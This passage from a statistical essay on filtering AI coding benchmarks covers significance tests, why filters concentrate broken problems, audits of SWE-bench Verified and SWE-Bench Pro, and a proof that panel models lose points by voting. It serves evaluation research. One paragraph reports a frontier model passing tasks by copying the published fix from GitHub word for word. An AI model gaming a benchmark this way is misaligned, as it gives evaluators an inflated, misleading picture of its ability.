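|*b* − *c*| > 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*)

The significance test does not use the total number of problems. If the first model alone solves *b* = 60 problems and the second alone solves *c* = 30, the difference of 30 exceeds the 18.6 required for significance. Removing 250 problems that both models solved from a set of 500 would double the gap from 6 to 12 percentage points, but *b* and *c* would stay the same, and so would the test result.

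Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on SWE-bench Verified in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. They kept only the 209 of its 500 problems that some, but not all, of the top 20 systems had solved. The range of scores among the top 30 more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, and three neighbouring pairs swapped places. Yet a paired test found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs, before or after the change. They recommend removing the problems that all or none of the top 20 solved to save money, but warn against presenting the wider spread as a more precise comparison.

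### When a wider gap outweighs the smaller sample

Real filters also remove problems on which the models' results vary from run to run, and this can make a comparison more or less precise. Two hypothetical rivals to the model in the worked example illustrate both outcomes. The first solves the middling problems 70% of the time instead of 50%, and is otherwise identical. The second solves every easy problem instead of 95% of them, and is otherwise identical. The table gives each rival's expected lead in percentage points, with the standard error of a paired comparison on fresh attempts:

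| | 500 problems, one attempt | 249 problems, one attempt | 249 problems, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rival's lead | 4.0 (SE 2.0) | 7.5 (SE 3.3) | 7.5 (SE 2.4) |
| Second rival's lead | 3.0 (SE 1.8) | 1.1 (SE 3.3) | 1.1 (SE 2.3) |

For the first rival, the wider gap slightly outweighs the smaller sample, so its lead grows from 2.0 to 2.3 standard errors with half as many attempts. Running each kept problem twice uses the original number of attempts and raises the lead to 3.1 standard errors. The filter helps here because the two models do not differ on the easy problems, which only added noise.

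The second rival's advantage is that it never fails easy problems, and the filter removes more than four fifths of those. Its lead falls from 1.7 standard errors to 0.3, and extra attempts hardly help. A developer who needs reliable code for routine tasks might well prefer this model, but the filtered benchmark would barely show its advantage.

A wider gap between two models therefore makes up for the smaller sample only if the lead grows by a larger factor than its standard error. Benchmark builders can check this by comparing the same models on the full and filtered sets with fresh, paired attempts. Adding suitable problems may be more useful than removing unsuitable ones. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbouring models at the top of SWE-bench Verified would take about 26,000 problems of the existing kind. About 900 would be enough if the two models disagreed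 just as often but one solved 60% of the problems they disagreed on.

### What the new score means

The model in the example scores 69% on the full set and 44% on the kept set, although its ability is the same. A low score after filtering therefore does not measure how much the model can do. If a filter keeps only the problems a model fails on a single attempt, the model's score on those attempts is exactly zero, however strong it is. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores on their test are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

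A score on the kept set still describes performance on those problems and can support comparisons between models on them. To get a score for all the candidates, the builder also needs fresh results on the dropped problems. In the example, assuming that the model would solve all the dropped problems again would give 72%, which is three points too high because of the regression to the mean described above.

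For the same reason, scores from before and after a filter do not belong on one trend line. Suppose a developer's old model scored 69% on the full set and 44% on the kept set, and its new model scores 60% on the kept set. The new model is 16 points better on the same problems, but a chart that compared its 60% with the old model's 69% would show a fall of 9 points.

A fixed correction cannot make the two series comparable either, because the correction needed depends on which problems each model solves. The hypothetical rivals score 73% and 72% on the full set, but 51.5% and 45.1% on the kept set. Adding 25 points to every filtered score would give the correct full-set score for the original model but not for either rival.

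A reliable trend needs results on a common set of problems. A builder can rerun older models on the new set, or keep running new models on the old one as long as it separates them. If older models are no longer available, models tested on both sets can link the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model that places many benchmarks and models on common scales, using each model's average score on each benchmark. This accounts for differences in benchmark difficulty, but averages don't show which problems a model solved. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves also doubles its weight in this method. Entering a full set and its filtered version as separate benchmarks would likewise count the kept problems twice.

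## Why removing solved problems concentrates broken ones

A *broken problem* is one whose statement or tests cause the grader to reject correct solutions. Even a perfect programmer may fail it, so a filter that removes solved problems tends to keep it. As models improve, the filter removes more of the sound problems, so broken ones make up a growing share of what is left, even if the benchmark's builder adds no new ones.

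### The share of broken problems among those left unsolved

Let *b* be the share of candidate problems that are broken, and *s* the chance that a model solves a sound one. Assume for now that nobody ever passes a broken problem. The unsolved problems then consist of all the broken ones, *b*, and the sound ones that the model fails, (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*). Therefore:

share broken among the unsolved = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

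The table applies this to 1,000 candidates, of which 50 (5%) are broken:

| Solve rate on sound problems | Score on all 1,000 | Sound problems left | Broken problems left | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

Broken problems are a small share of what the filter keeps when the model is weak, but most of it when the model solves 98% of the sound problems. If 5% of the benchmark is broken, that model scores 93.1%. It seems to have 6.9 points left to gain, but 5 of those points come from broken problems and only 1.9 from problems it could solve.

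The share of broken problems after filtering also depends on how many problems the filter removes. It is at most *b*, the broken share before filtering, divided by the fraction of problems kept, because filtering can't add broken problems. AutoCodeBench's filter kept about 75% of the Python problems, so if 5% were broken before filtering, at most 6.7% were broken afterward. If a filter kept only 10% of the problems, up to 50% of those left could be broken.

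LiveCodeBench has a small example of this effect. *GVS5H* identified the four problems with several right answers in a sample of 100 hard ones. Grading these four by the original contests' rules raised Claude Fable 5's score from 87.4% to 90.4%, so 4% of the problems had caused 24% of its failures. Qwen3.6-35B, which had scored only 25%, gained one point, so they had caused only about 1% of its failures.

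Problems with several right answers are common in contests. *CodeElo* (2025) reports that 30 of 100 randomly selected problems needed a special judge, a program that checks whether an answer is valid instead of comparing it with a stored one. If a benchmark builder fails to provide a special judge for even a few of these problems, they will end up among the problems that strong models fail.

### When models pass broken problems

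Models do sometimes pass broken problems. They may guess a detail that the statement leaves out, or remember it from training, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with Django's `edit_only` setting. If a model passes a broken problem with probability *g*, the formula becomes:

share broken among the unsolved = *b*(1 − *g*) / (*b*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

If 5% of problems are broken, *s* = 0.98 and *g* = 0.3, broken problems make up 65% of those left after filtering, instead of 72%. If *g* equals *s*, the filter does not change their share, and if *g* is higher, it reduces it. Memorization is still a poor way to clean a benchmark, because the broken problems that remain are the ones the panel had not memorized, and a later model that has memorized them will gain an unfair lead.

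The share of broken problems rises whenever they survive the filter more often than sound ones. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* on ImageNet, a set of photographs for testing image classifiers. A mislabeled photograph resembles a broken problem because a classifier that names the object correctly is marked wrong. People had checked the labels of all 50,000 photographs and found 11.1% of them wrong. Among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers failed, 61% were mislabeled.

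These figures imply that only about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs remained after filtering. Each of the others was removed because at least one classifier's answer matched its wrong label. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled photographs remained, so the share of wrong labels still rose more than fivefold.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Tests can also be too weak and accept wrong programs. Filtering out solved problems removes these rather than concentrating them, because a hard problem with weak tests looks solved.

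*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that has to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple solution walks each path separately, which is fast on random trees because they are shallow, but exceeds the time limit on a tree that is one long chain. It would pass tests that use only random trees.

HardTests is a collection of 26,600 contest problems with stronger tests. GPT-4o wrote programs that generate test inputs, including some designed to make slow or careless solutions fail. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions, and HardTests includes a test only if two of those solutions agreed closely.

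They compared these tests with older ones on 1,253 AtCoder and Codeforces problems, using official tests or the site's own judge to determine which programs were correct. The table gives the share of passing programs that were correct. TACO is an earlier collection of contest problems.

| Author of the programs | Difficulty | TACO tests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Easiest | 96.4% | 95.2% |
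| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Hardest | 17.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | Easiest | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o | Hardest | 63.3% | 82.4% |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the small Qwen model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. This share is higher than on easy problems partly because the model writes fewer correct programs and more wrong ones that could pass. But HardTests did much better on the same programs, so TACO's tests also contributed. TACO's tests also rejected about 21% of the Qwen model's correct programs.

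False passes can cause a filter to drop problems that the model rarely solves. Suppose a model correctly solves a problem on 2% of attempts, but the tests accept a fifth of its wrong programs. The measured solve rate is then about 22%. A filter that drops a problem after one pass in four attempts would drop this one 62% of the time, compared with 8% if the tests were accurate.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

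The February 2026 post in which OpenAI reported its contamination probes also describes an audit for faulty problems. The audit covered the 138 of the 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem statement. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the statement did not specify. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its statement described only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

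The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may include more. Without a comparison group, the audit cannot show that failed problems are broken more often than solved ones.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models judge whether each problem's tests would reject a reasonable fix, and flagged a problem only if both agreed. This method caught 89% of the problems known to have overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fine. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 23% of all problems, 85% of those that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of those submissions had solved.

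The top submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged problems and 88% of the others. With those figures as *g* and *s*, the second formula shows that 64% of these submissions' failures were on flagged problems.

Flagged problems might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the overly strict tests. Of the 2,186 failed solutions they then re-graded, 61% passed. Looser tests pass more solutions even when the original tests were fair, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions passed. The difference supports the flags, although some of the solutions that passed may still be wrong.

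*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in SWE-Gym, a collection similar to SWE-bench Verified but used for training. AI agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the problem statement, and a problem counted as broken only if its tests rejected a fix that the agents considered reasonable. In a sample of 512 problems, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts were broken, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Labels that people had given the problems for another study showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%.

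Zhang and colleagues also repaired some problems by adding the missing requirement to the statement. The small model then passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each repaired problem, while its results on unchanged problems stayed the same. That is good evidence that missing information had caused many of the failures.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, this time of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended five months earlier. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents then inspected and ran the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task.

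The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the second found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the automated filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

OpenAI's definition of "broken" is wider than the one used here because it includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, 24.7% of the benchmark would still be broken. A model that failed all the remaining broken tasks could score at most about 75%, but the best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them.

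Agents with internet access could pass even the most unreasonable tests by looking up the original fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that a frontier model copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 shows about difficulty

Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the benchmark, in October 2026. Automated checks compared the instructions with the tests, and a language model looked for unfair failures in runs by four agent set-ups. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the suspect tasks. The builders repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. These changes affected 66% of the original benchmark, far more than OpenAI's figure of 30%, partly because they include many repairs to the grading software.

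In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions did not state. One asked for a list of installed Mac applications. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected `Sample`, but a reasonable reading of the instructions gave `Sample.app`. The builders added the missing rule to the instructions and left the test unchanged. To check such repairs, an engineer who had not seen the original task wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the builders accepted the repair only if that solution passed.

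The repairs help explain why frontier systems now solve about 99% of the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* traces 27 of the instruction repairs. Every model configuration had failed the same 18 of those tasks before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18. A solve-rate filter on the original benchmark would have kept all 18 as its hardest tasks, although most needed only a clearer instruction.

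A repair could also make a task too easy by giving away the solution. The builders tried to prevent this by stating what the program must do, not how the reference solution does it. More seriously, the review of failed runs could find only unfair failures, not wrong solutions that passed. A separate check looked for weak tests, and the builders discarded 33 tasks for insufficient testing, but any remaining tasks with weak tests would inflate the 99%.

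*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a similar case in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. The benchmark's faults became apparent once agents scored near the maximum, and its builders corrected them in a new version.

A task qualified for the 51-task Hard split if at least two of five model families failed it. This gave 54 candidates, and experts removed three. Every remaining task has a reference solution that passes, and at least one model run has solved it.

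The experts removed only 6% of the candidates, which suggests that the earlier repairs had fixed most of the faults. However, the builders edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks in the Hard split after selecting them. According to the paper, repairs changed the instructions of 167 of the 642 tasks overall. This means at least 76% of the tasks in the Hard split had such an edit, compared with at most about 22% of the tasks outside it.

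Some tasks probably entered the Hard split because their instructions were unclear, and they may no longer be hard now that the instructions have been edited. The split still contains hard tasks, though, since three of the weaker systems fail more than 40% of it. Rerunning the selection on the edited tasks would show how many still belong there.

### Ways to remove broken problems

A builder can set a lower limit on the solve rate as well as an upper one, as LiveCodeBench-Plus does. This removes every problem that no model solves. In the earlier example with a 98% solve rate, it would remove all 69 unsolved problems, including the 19 sound ones that future models might solve. A lower limit would also remove sound tasks from SWE-Gym, where the small model never solved 138 of the 1,087 tasks that passed Zhang and colleagues' audit.

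A lower limit on solve rate also misses broken problems that models sometimes pass. In the SWE-Gym sample, dropping the never-solved tasks would have removed only 57 of the 142 broken ones. One of the other 85 asked for a warning message without giving its wording, but the test required the exact words of the original. In one set of eight attempts, every program added a warning. The two that reproduced the original sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording, so the solve rate on this task is a poor measure of programming skill.

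The mildest lower limit on solve rate is to require that at least one model solve each problem. This discards fewer sound problems than a higher limit would, but a single pass shows only that the tests can be passed, which the reference solution already shows. The model may have guessed or remembered the expected detail. Passes by many models with clearly different programs are much better evidence that the tests are fair, and Aggarwal and Hu used them to choose their known-fine problems. But a benchmark builder who wants hard problems can't use ones that nearly every model solves.

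Failed attempts cannot settle whether a problem is broken either. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of dependent software requests, had 18 test conditions out of 226 that none of 19 models passed in five attempts each. Many of the models share a training background, so the 95 failures on each condition are not independent evidence. The paper concludes that screening for conditions no model passes "nominates and does not prove", and that review has to follow.

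Expert review is the only one of these remedies that can keep sound problems no model has solved. Filtering first reduces the work, because reviewers can start with the 69 unsolved problems instead of all 1,000. But the review has to be very accurate. Suppose reviewers catch 89% of the broken problems and wrongly reject 4% of the sound ones, the rates that Aggarwal and Hu measured for their judges. About 24 problems would remain, and 23% of them would still be broken. Reviewing all 1,000 problems before filtering would give the same result. Human reviewers miss faults too, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, where three people had checked each problem before release.

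A benchmark can stay hard after its faults are removed. Guo selected 444 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed and whose labels two separate human checks had confirmed. Other classifiers' accuracy rose from 22% to 44%, but they still failed more than half of the selected photographs.

Reviewers also need to examine some solved problems, because weak tests let wrong solutions pass. Zhang and colleagues found that 26% of the distinct passing solutions they checked were wrong. The share was similar for problems the small model seldom solved and those it always solved, so no solve-rate cutoff would have singled out the problems with wrong passing solutions.

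In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing its overall findings without a verdict on each task. Evaluators who still use either benchmark therefore cannot remove the tasks that OpenAI's engineers rejected, or check whether they agree with those rejections.

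## Why a model loses by helping to choose the problems

A filter can distort a comparison between models even when every problem is sound and every test is accurate. If two models solve equally many candidate problems but only one was on the panel whose results decided which problems to keep, that model tends to score lower on the kept set. The *own-vote penalty* is the number of points a model loses on the kept set because it was on the panel in place of an outside model. In November 2026, Li proved that this penalty is never negative under a common kind of filter, and measured its size on archived results.

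The proof covers filters that keep a problem if fewer than a set number of panel members pass it. Each member's vote is its single pass or fail result on that problem.

### When one vote decides

If a filter keeps only the problems that fewer than two of four models pass, the fourth model's result matters only when exactly one of the other three passes. The filter then keeps the problem if the fourth model fails and drops it if the fourth model passes. If two or more of the others pass, the filter drops the problem whatever the fourth model does. If none of them passes, the filter keeps the problem, because the fourth model can add only one pass.

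Suppose models M and U are the two options for the fourth seat, and each solves five of the eight candidate problems:

| Problem | Passes among the other three | M | U | Kept if M votes | Kept if U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | pass | fail | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | fail | pass | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | pass | fail | no | yes |
| 4 | 1 | pass | fail | no | yes |
| 5 | 1 | fail | pass | yes | no |
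| 6 | 1 | fail | pass | yes | no |
| 7 | 2 or more | pass | pass | no | no |
| 8 | 2 or more | pass | pass | no | no |

With M on the panel, problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 stay. M solves one of the four (25%) and U solves three (75%). With U on the panel instead, problems 1 to 4 stay, and M scores 75% and U 25%. Both models score 62.5% on the full set, so the 50-point gap comes entirely from the choice of the fourth panel member.

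The vote decides whether the filter keeps problems 3 to 6, and M and U have different results on each of them. If both had passed problem 3, the filter would have dropped it whichever of them was on the panel. The penalty doesn't depend on luck, so unlike the rebound from regression to the mean, it would remain even if each model's results were identical on every run.

### The identity and its proof

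Let *H* be the kept set when M votes and *H*′ the kept set when U has the seat instead. |*H*| and |*H*′| are the numbers of problems in them, and *s* and *s*′ are M's scores on them. Some problems stay only when M votes, and *e* is the number of these. Similarly, *l* is the number of problems that stay only when U votes. Then:

*s*′ − *s* = [*e* × *s*′ + *l* × (1 − *s*′)] / |*H*|

The left side is M's own-vote penalty. The proof has four steps:

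1. The other members' results are the same in both cases. Swapping M for U therefore changes a problem's status only if the others leave it one pass short of the threshold and M and U have different results.
2. M fails all *e* problems that stay only when M votes, since a pass would have removed them. M passes all *l* problems that stay only when U votes, because its pass is what removes them from *H*.
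3. M solves *s*′ × |*H*′| problems in *H*′. Going from *H*′ to *H* takes away *l* problems that M solves and adds *e* that it fails. So M solves *s*′ × |*H*′| − *l* problems in *H*, and |*H*| = |*H*′| − *l* + *e*.
4. Dividing the solved problems by |*H*| gives *s* = (*s*′ × |*H*′| − *l*) / |*H*|. Replacing |*H*′| with |*H*| + *l* − *e* and rearranging gives the identity.

A score is between 0 and 1, so nothing on the right side can be negative. M's own vote therefore either lowers its score or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any panel, threshold and set of candidates, as long as both kept sets contain at least one problem.

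In the example, *e* is 2 (problems 5 and 6), *l* is 2 (problems 3 and 4), *s*′ is 0.75 and |*H*| is 4. The formula gives [2 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25] / 4 = 0.5, the same 50 points as before.

The two terms matter differently for strong and weak models. If M solves 90% of *H*′, each failed problem that its vote adds lowers its score nine times as much as each solved problem that its vote removes. If M solves 10%, the ratio is reversed. With a panel of one model and one attempt per problem, the score on those attempts is always zero, so the penalty is all of *s*′.

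### Filters the proof does not cover

Some filters also set a lower limit on the solve rate. Votes have the opposite effect at this limit, because a pass counts toward keeping a problem and a failure counts toward removing it. If the filter in the example kept every problem with at least one pass, M would score 71% with its own vote and 57% with U's.

A filter with both an upper and a lower limit combines the two effects. If it kept only the problems that exactly one of the four members passes, M would score 33% when M votes and 67% when U votes in its place. M still loses, but by 33 points instead of 50. M could have gained if more problems had been at the lower limit than at the upper one.

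The proof also fails for filters that pool several attempts per model. Suppose a panel has two members, each makes four attempts at each problem, and a problem stays if fewer than four of the eight attempts pass. The first member never solves anything. There are two candidate problems. Model M solves the first in three of its four attempts, model U solves it every time, and neither ever solves the second. If M is the second member, both problems stay and M scores 37.5%. If U is the second member, only the second problem stays and M scores zero. Being on the panel raises M's score because its one failure keeps in a problem that it usually solves. Such cases may be rare, but a builder who pools attempts has to measure the penalty rather than assume it exists.

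Benchmark builders sometimes worry instead that a model gains an advantage by helping to choose the problems. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety for Japanese language models, checked for this. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that filtered the questions, scored 9.06, below the 9.36 of Claude Opus 4.1, which had not taken part. The paper treats this as evidence against an advantage, but the evidence is weak because Opus may be the safer model.

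### The size of the penalty

The identity determines the sign of the penalty but not its size, which depends on how many problems are at the threshold and how often models disagree on them. Li measured the size with archived pass/fail results for BigCodeBench, using BigCodeBench-Hard's 50% threshold.

For each panel size from 4 to 96, the experiment drew 100 panels at random and scored panel members on two kept sets. For the first set, an outside model replaced the member under study. For the second, the same outside model replaced a different member, so the member under study still voted. The penalty is the first score minus the second. Both panels include the outside model and differ in only one member, so the identity guarantees that the penalty is never negative in any comparison.

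With 8 members, a model lost 4.07 points on average (95% interval 3.71 to 4.37). With 96, it lost 0.39. The same experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, gave larger penalties:

| Benchmark | Panel size | Penalty in points | Penalty × panel size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 | 32.6 |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 | 37.4 |
| MMLU | 4 | 9.8 | 39.2 |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 | 51.8 |
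| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 | 66.0 |

The last column multiplies the average penalty by the number of panel members, which gives the sum of their penalties. On BigCodeBench, this sum stayed between 32.3 and 37.7 at every panel size, so a larger panel divided roughly the same total loss among more models. On MMLU, the sum grew with the panel, so going from 8 to 64 members cut the average penalty by a factor of about 6 rather than 8.

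These figures allow rough estimates for real benchmarks. The leaderboard behind BigCodeBench-Hard had 96 models, so the penalty for each was probably around 0.4 points, less than one of its 148 tasks is worth. Aider's polyglot benchmark used seven models and a similar threshold. If the BigCodeBench pattern held, each of the seven lost about 5 points, or 11 of the 225 exercises, which would matter when comparing one of them with a newer model. But the estimate for Aider is much less certain, because its builders chose top models and its exercises are quite different from BigCodeBench's tasks.

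Li drew panels at random from all the models in the archive, whereas benchmark builders usually choose strong models. Strong models may disagree more or less often than randomly drawn ones on problems at the threshold, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Why the penalty shrinks as the panel grows

A vote matters less on a large panel because fewer problems are exactly one pass short of the threshold. Suppose problems vary evenly in difficulty, from those that no model solves to those that all models solve. On a panel of eight, the number of passes among the other seven members is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 7, so M's vote decides one problem in eight. On a panel of 96, it decides one in 96.

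The drop would be much smaller if all problems were equally hard, with every model having a 50% chance of solving each one. Most problems would then have solve rates near the threshold of one half, and M's vote would decide 27% of the problems on a panel of 8 and still 8% on a panel of 96. The measured penalty on BigCodeBench fell about tenfold between these panel sizes, which is much closer to the prediction for problems of varied difficulty.

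Political scientists have had a similar argument about elections. Traditional measures of voting power treat each vote as an independent coin flip, so the chance that one vote is decisive falls only with the square root of the number of voters. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) found that in American and European elections the chance is almost inversely proportional to the number of voters, because large electorates do not produce much closer results than small ones. Regional and national swings move many voters in the same direction. Similarly, a hard problem makes most of the models on a panel fail together, so adding models does not bring many more problems close to an even split.

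### Answers that did not vote

The proof requires that the results used as votes are also the results that determine the score. A builder may instead score the model on new answers, for example to a differently worded prompt. Let *t* and *t*′ be M's scores on *H* and *H*′ with these new answers. Let *t*ₑ be its score on the *e* problems that stay only when M votes, and *t*ₗ its score on the *l* problems that stay only when U votes. The identity becomes:

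*t*′ − *t* = [*e* × (*t*′ − *t*ₑ) + *l* × (*t*ₗ − *t*′)] / |*H*|

For the answers that voted, *t*ₑ is 0 and *t*ₗ is 1, which gives the earlier formula. For new answers they can take any value from 0 to 1, so the result can be positive, zero or negative. The eight-problem example can show all three. Suppose M's new answers still pass problem 1 and fail problem 2, but may differ on the four problems that its vote decided:

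| New answers that pass, among problems 3 to 6 | M's score if M voted | M's score if U voted | M's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4, as before | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 3 and 5 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 5 and 6 | 75% | 25% | −50 points |

M loses if its new answers tend to pass and fail on the same problems as its old ones. BigCodeBench offers a way to test whether real models do this, because it has two prompt formats for the same tasks. According to its leaderboard, the Complete format gives the model a long structured description in the code it must complete, and the Instruct format gives it brief instructions in ordinary language.

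Li had panels of eight models vote with their Complete answers, then scored the members on their Instruct answers. The members lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the Complete answers used for voting. (The 4.05 differs slightly from the earlier 4.07 because this test used only the 124 models with results in both formats.) Ten models that had not voted on either panel scored almost the same on the two kept sets, so a general change in difficulty does not explain the loss. After subtracting the change in these ten models' scores, the members' loss was 1.22 points, with a 95% interval of 1.04 to 1.41.

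A model that helped choose the problems lost 31–34% as much in the format that wasn't used to choose them as in the format that was. This held across panel sizes from 4 to 64 and when the two formats swapped roles. About a third of the loss therefore comes from weaknesses that a model has in both formats, and the rest from how it did with one particular prompt.

A second run would probably not remove the other two thirds. BigCodeBench ranks models by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word or word fragment. A second run with the same prompt should produce nearly the same program, so most of the four-point penalty would probably remain. On a benchmark that samples answers at random, a second run should remove more of the penalty. The archive holds only one run per model and format, so Li could not test either case.

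### A real panel of eight

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, allows a check on a panel that benchmark builders actually chose. Its builders removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Archived MMLU results exist for five of the eight, but from different runs than those used to filter the questions. Li compared these five with outside models of similar overall accuracy. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, the five did 1.68 points worse relative to their overall scores than the outside models did (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). None of the 53,130 possible groups of five outside models had as large a loss when treated as panel members in the same calculation.

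Results varied widely around the average. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one point each, and Yi-6B gained 1.06. Yi-6B is an example of a panel member that did better than its peers on answers that were not used to choose the problems.

A second comparison used six of the panel's models and MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which have up to ten answer options. The estimated loss was similar, at 1.57 points, but about 14% of the groups of outside models lost at least as much, so this is much weaker evidence of a penalty.

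Neither comparison isolates the effect of a model's own vote. MMLU-Pro's builders also reviewed the questions after filtering, and the release doesn't show which questions each step removed. Four of the eight models on the panel belonged to the Llama-2 line, so part of the Llama models' loss may come from the votes of other models in that line. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had already reported this effect in filters based on a single model.

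## When filtering changes the ranking of models

A penalty of a few points matters most when it changes which model ranks higher. The own-vote penalty can reverse the order of two models with close scores, and so can votes from models related to one of them. But models also swap places by chance when a benchmark shrinks, so a changed ranking does not by itself show that the filter was unfair.

### Lower scores, unequal losses and reversed orders

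An evaluator can show that a filter lowers scores by comparing just one model's fresh results on the full set and the filtered set. Scores nearly always fall, since benchmark builders remove solved problems to make them fall.

Filtering can lower some models' scores more than others' just because the remaining problems are harder, so unequal drops don't prove that the filter puts some models at a disadvantage. Suppose half of a benchmark is easy and half is hard. A strong model solves all the easy problems and 80% of the hard ones, and a weak model solves 60% and 20%. Removing the easy half takes the strong model from 90% to 80% and the weak one from 40% to 20%, so the weak model loses twice as many points. A fair test compares models that had similar scores before filtering, or compares the kept set with other subsets of similar difficulty.

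In a reversal, one model leads on the full set and the other leads on the problems that the filter keeps. Both leads must be larger than chance would produce to establish a reversal. Suppose model A alone solves 60 of 500 problems and model B alone solves 40. A's lead of 20 just exceeds the 19.6 needed in the paired test. On the 100 problems that a filter keeps, A alone solves 12 and B alone solves 18. B is now ahead by 6, but it would need a lead of about 11 to establish a reversal.

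Large leaderboards make it harder to tell whether filtering caused a change in ranking, because 153 models form 11,628 pairs and some will pass an ordinary significance test by chance. The evaluator has to either set a stricter significance threshold for each pair or count how many pairs change order in random subsets of the same size as the filtered benchmark.

Even an established reversal in ranking may occur because one model really is better at hard problems and worse at easy ones. To show that the choice of panel models caused the reversal, an evaluator has to change which models are on the panel while keeping its size and strength about the same.

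### Filtering with one model at a time

Phang, Chen, Huang and Bowman ran an early direct test in 2021, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 language models of the time, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and four sets of test questions. Two of the sets ask how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each model in turn filtered each set, using a method called AFLite:

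1. Train the filtering model on a small part of the task's training data, and use it to convert every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers to answer the questions from those numbers alone, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Remove every test question that at least a set share of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat until a round finds few easy questions left in the training data.

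The scored models were trained separately from the models that did the filtering, so none of the scored answers were used as votes in the filtering. The proof about a model's own vote therefore does not apply.

Filtering with a stronger model generally left questions that were harder for all models. On MNLI, one of the inference sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model filtered it, none scored above 45%, where guessing among the three answers would give about 33%.

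The ranking of the models depended on which model had done the filtering, even among models that did not share a pretrained base with the filter. Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for part of this effect. On the two inference sets, strong filters compressed all the scores into a range of about ten points, so a few more right or wrong answers could move a model several places.

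The results for models that shared a base model with the filter are harder to attribute to chance. Nearly all of them fell several places from their rank on the unfiltered set, and none rose. The models in the middle of the ranking are the most informative because they had room to move either way. If the changes were due to chance, some of those models would have risen.

The study also looked at questions that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such set, ANLI, the target was RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models tested scored near chance on these rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. There were too few such sets and target models to say how general the effect is.

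Doubtful answers may explain part of the change in ranking. Five people had labelled each question in the inference sets, and they agreed less on the questions that stronger filters kept. Some of these questions may be mislabelled, in which case the filters concentrated faulty questions, as they do in code benchmarks.

### When one model line holds half the votes

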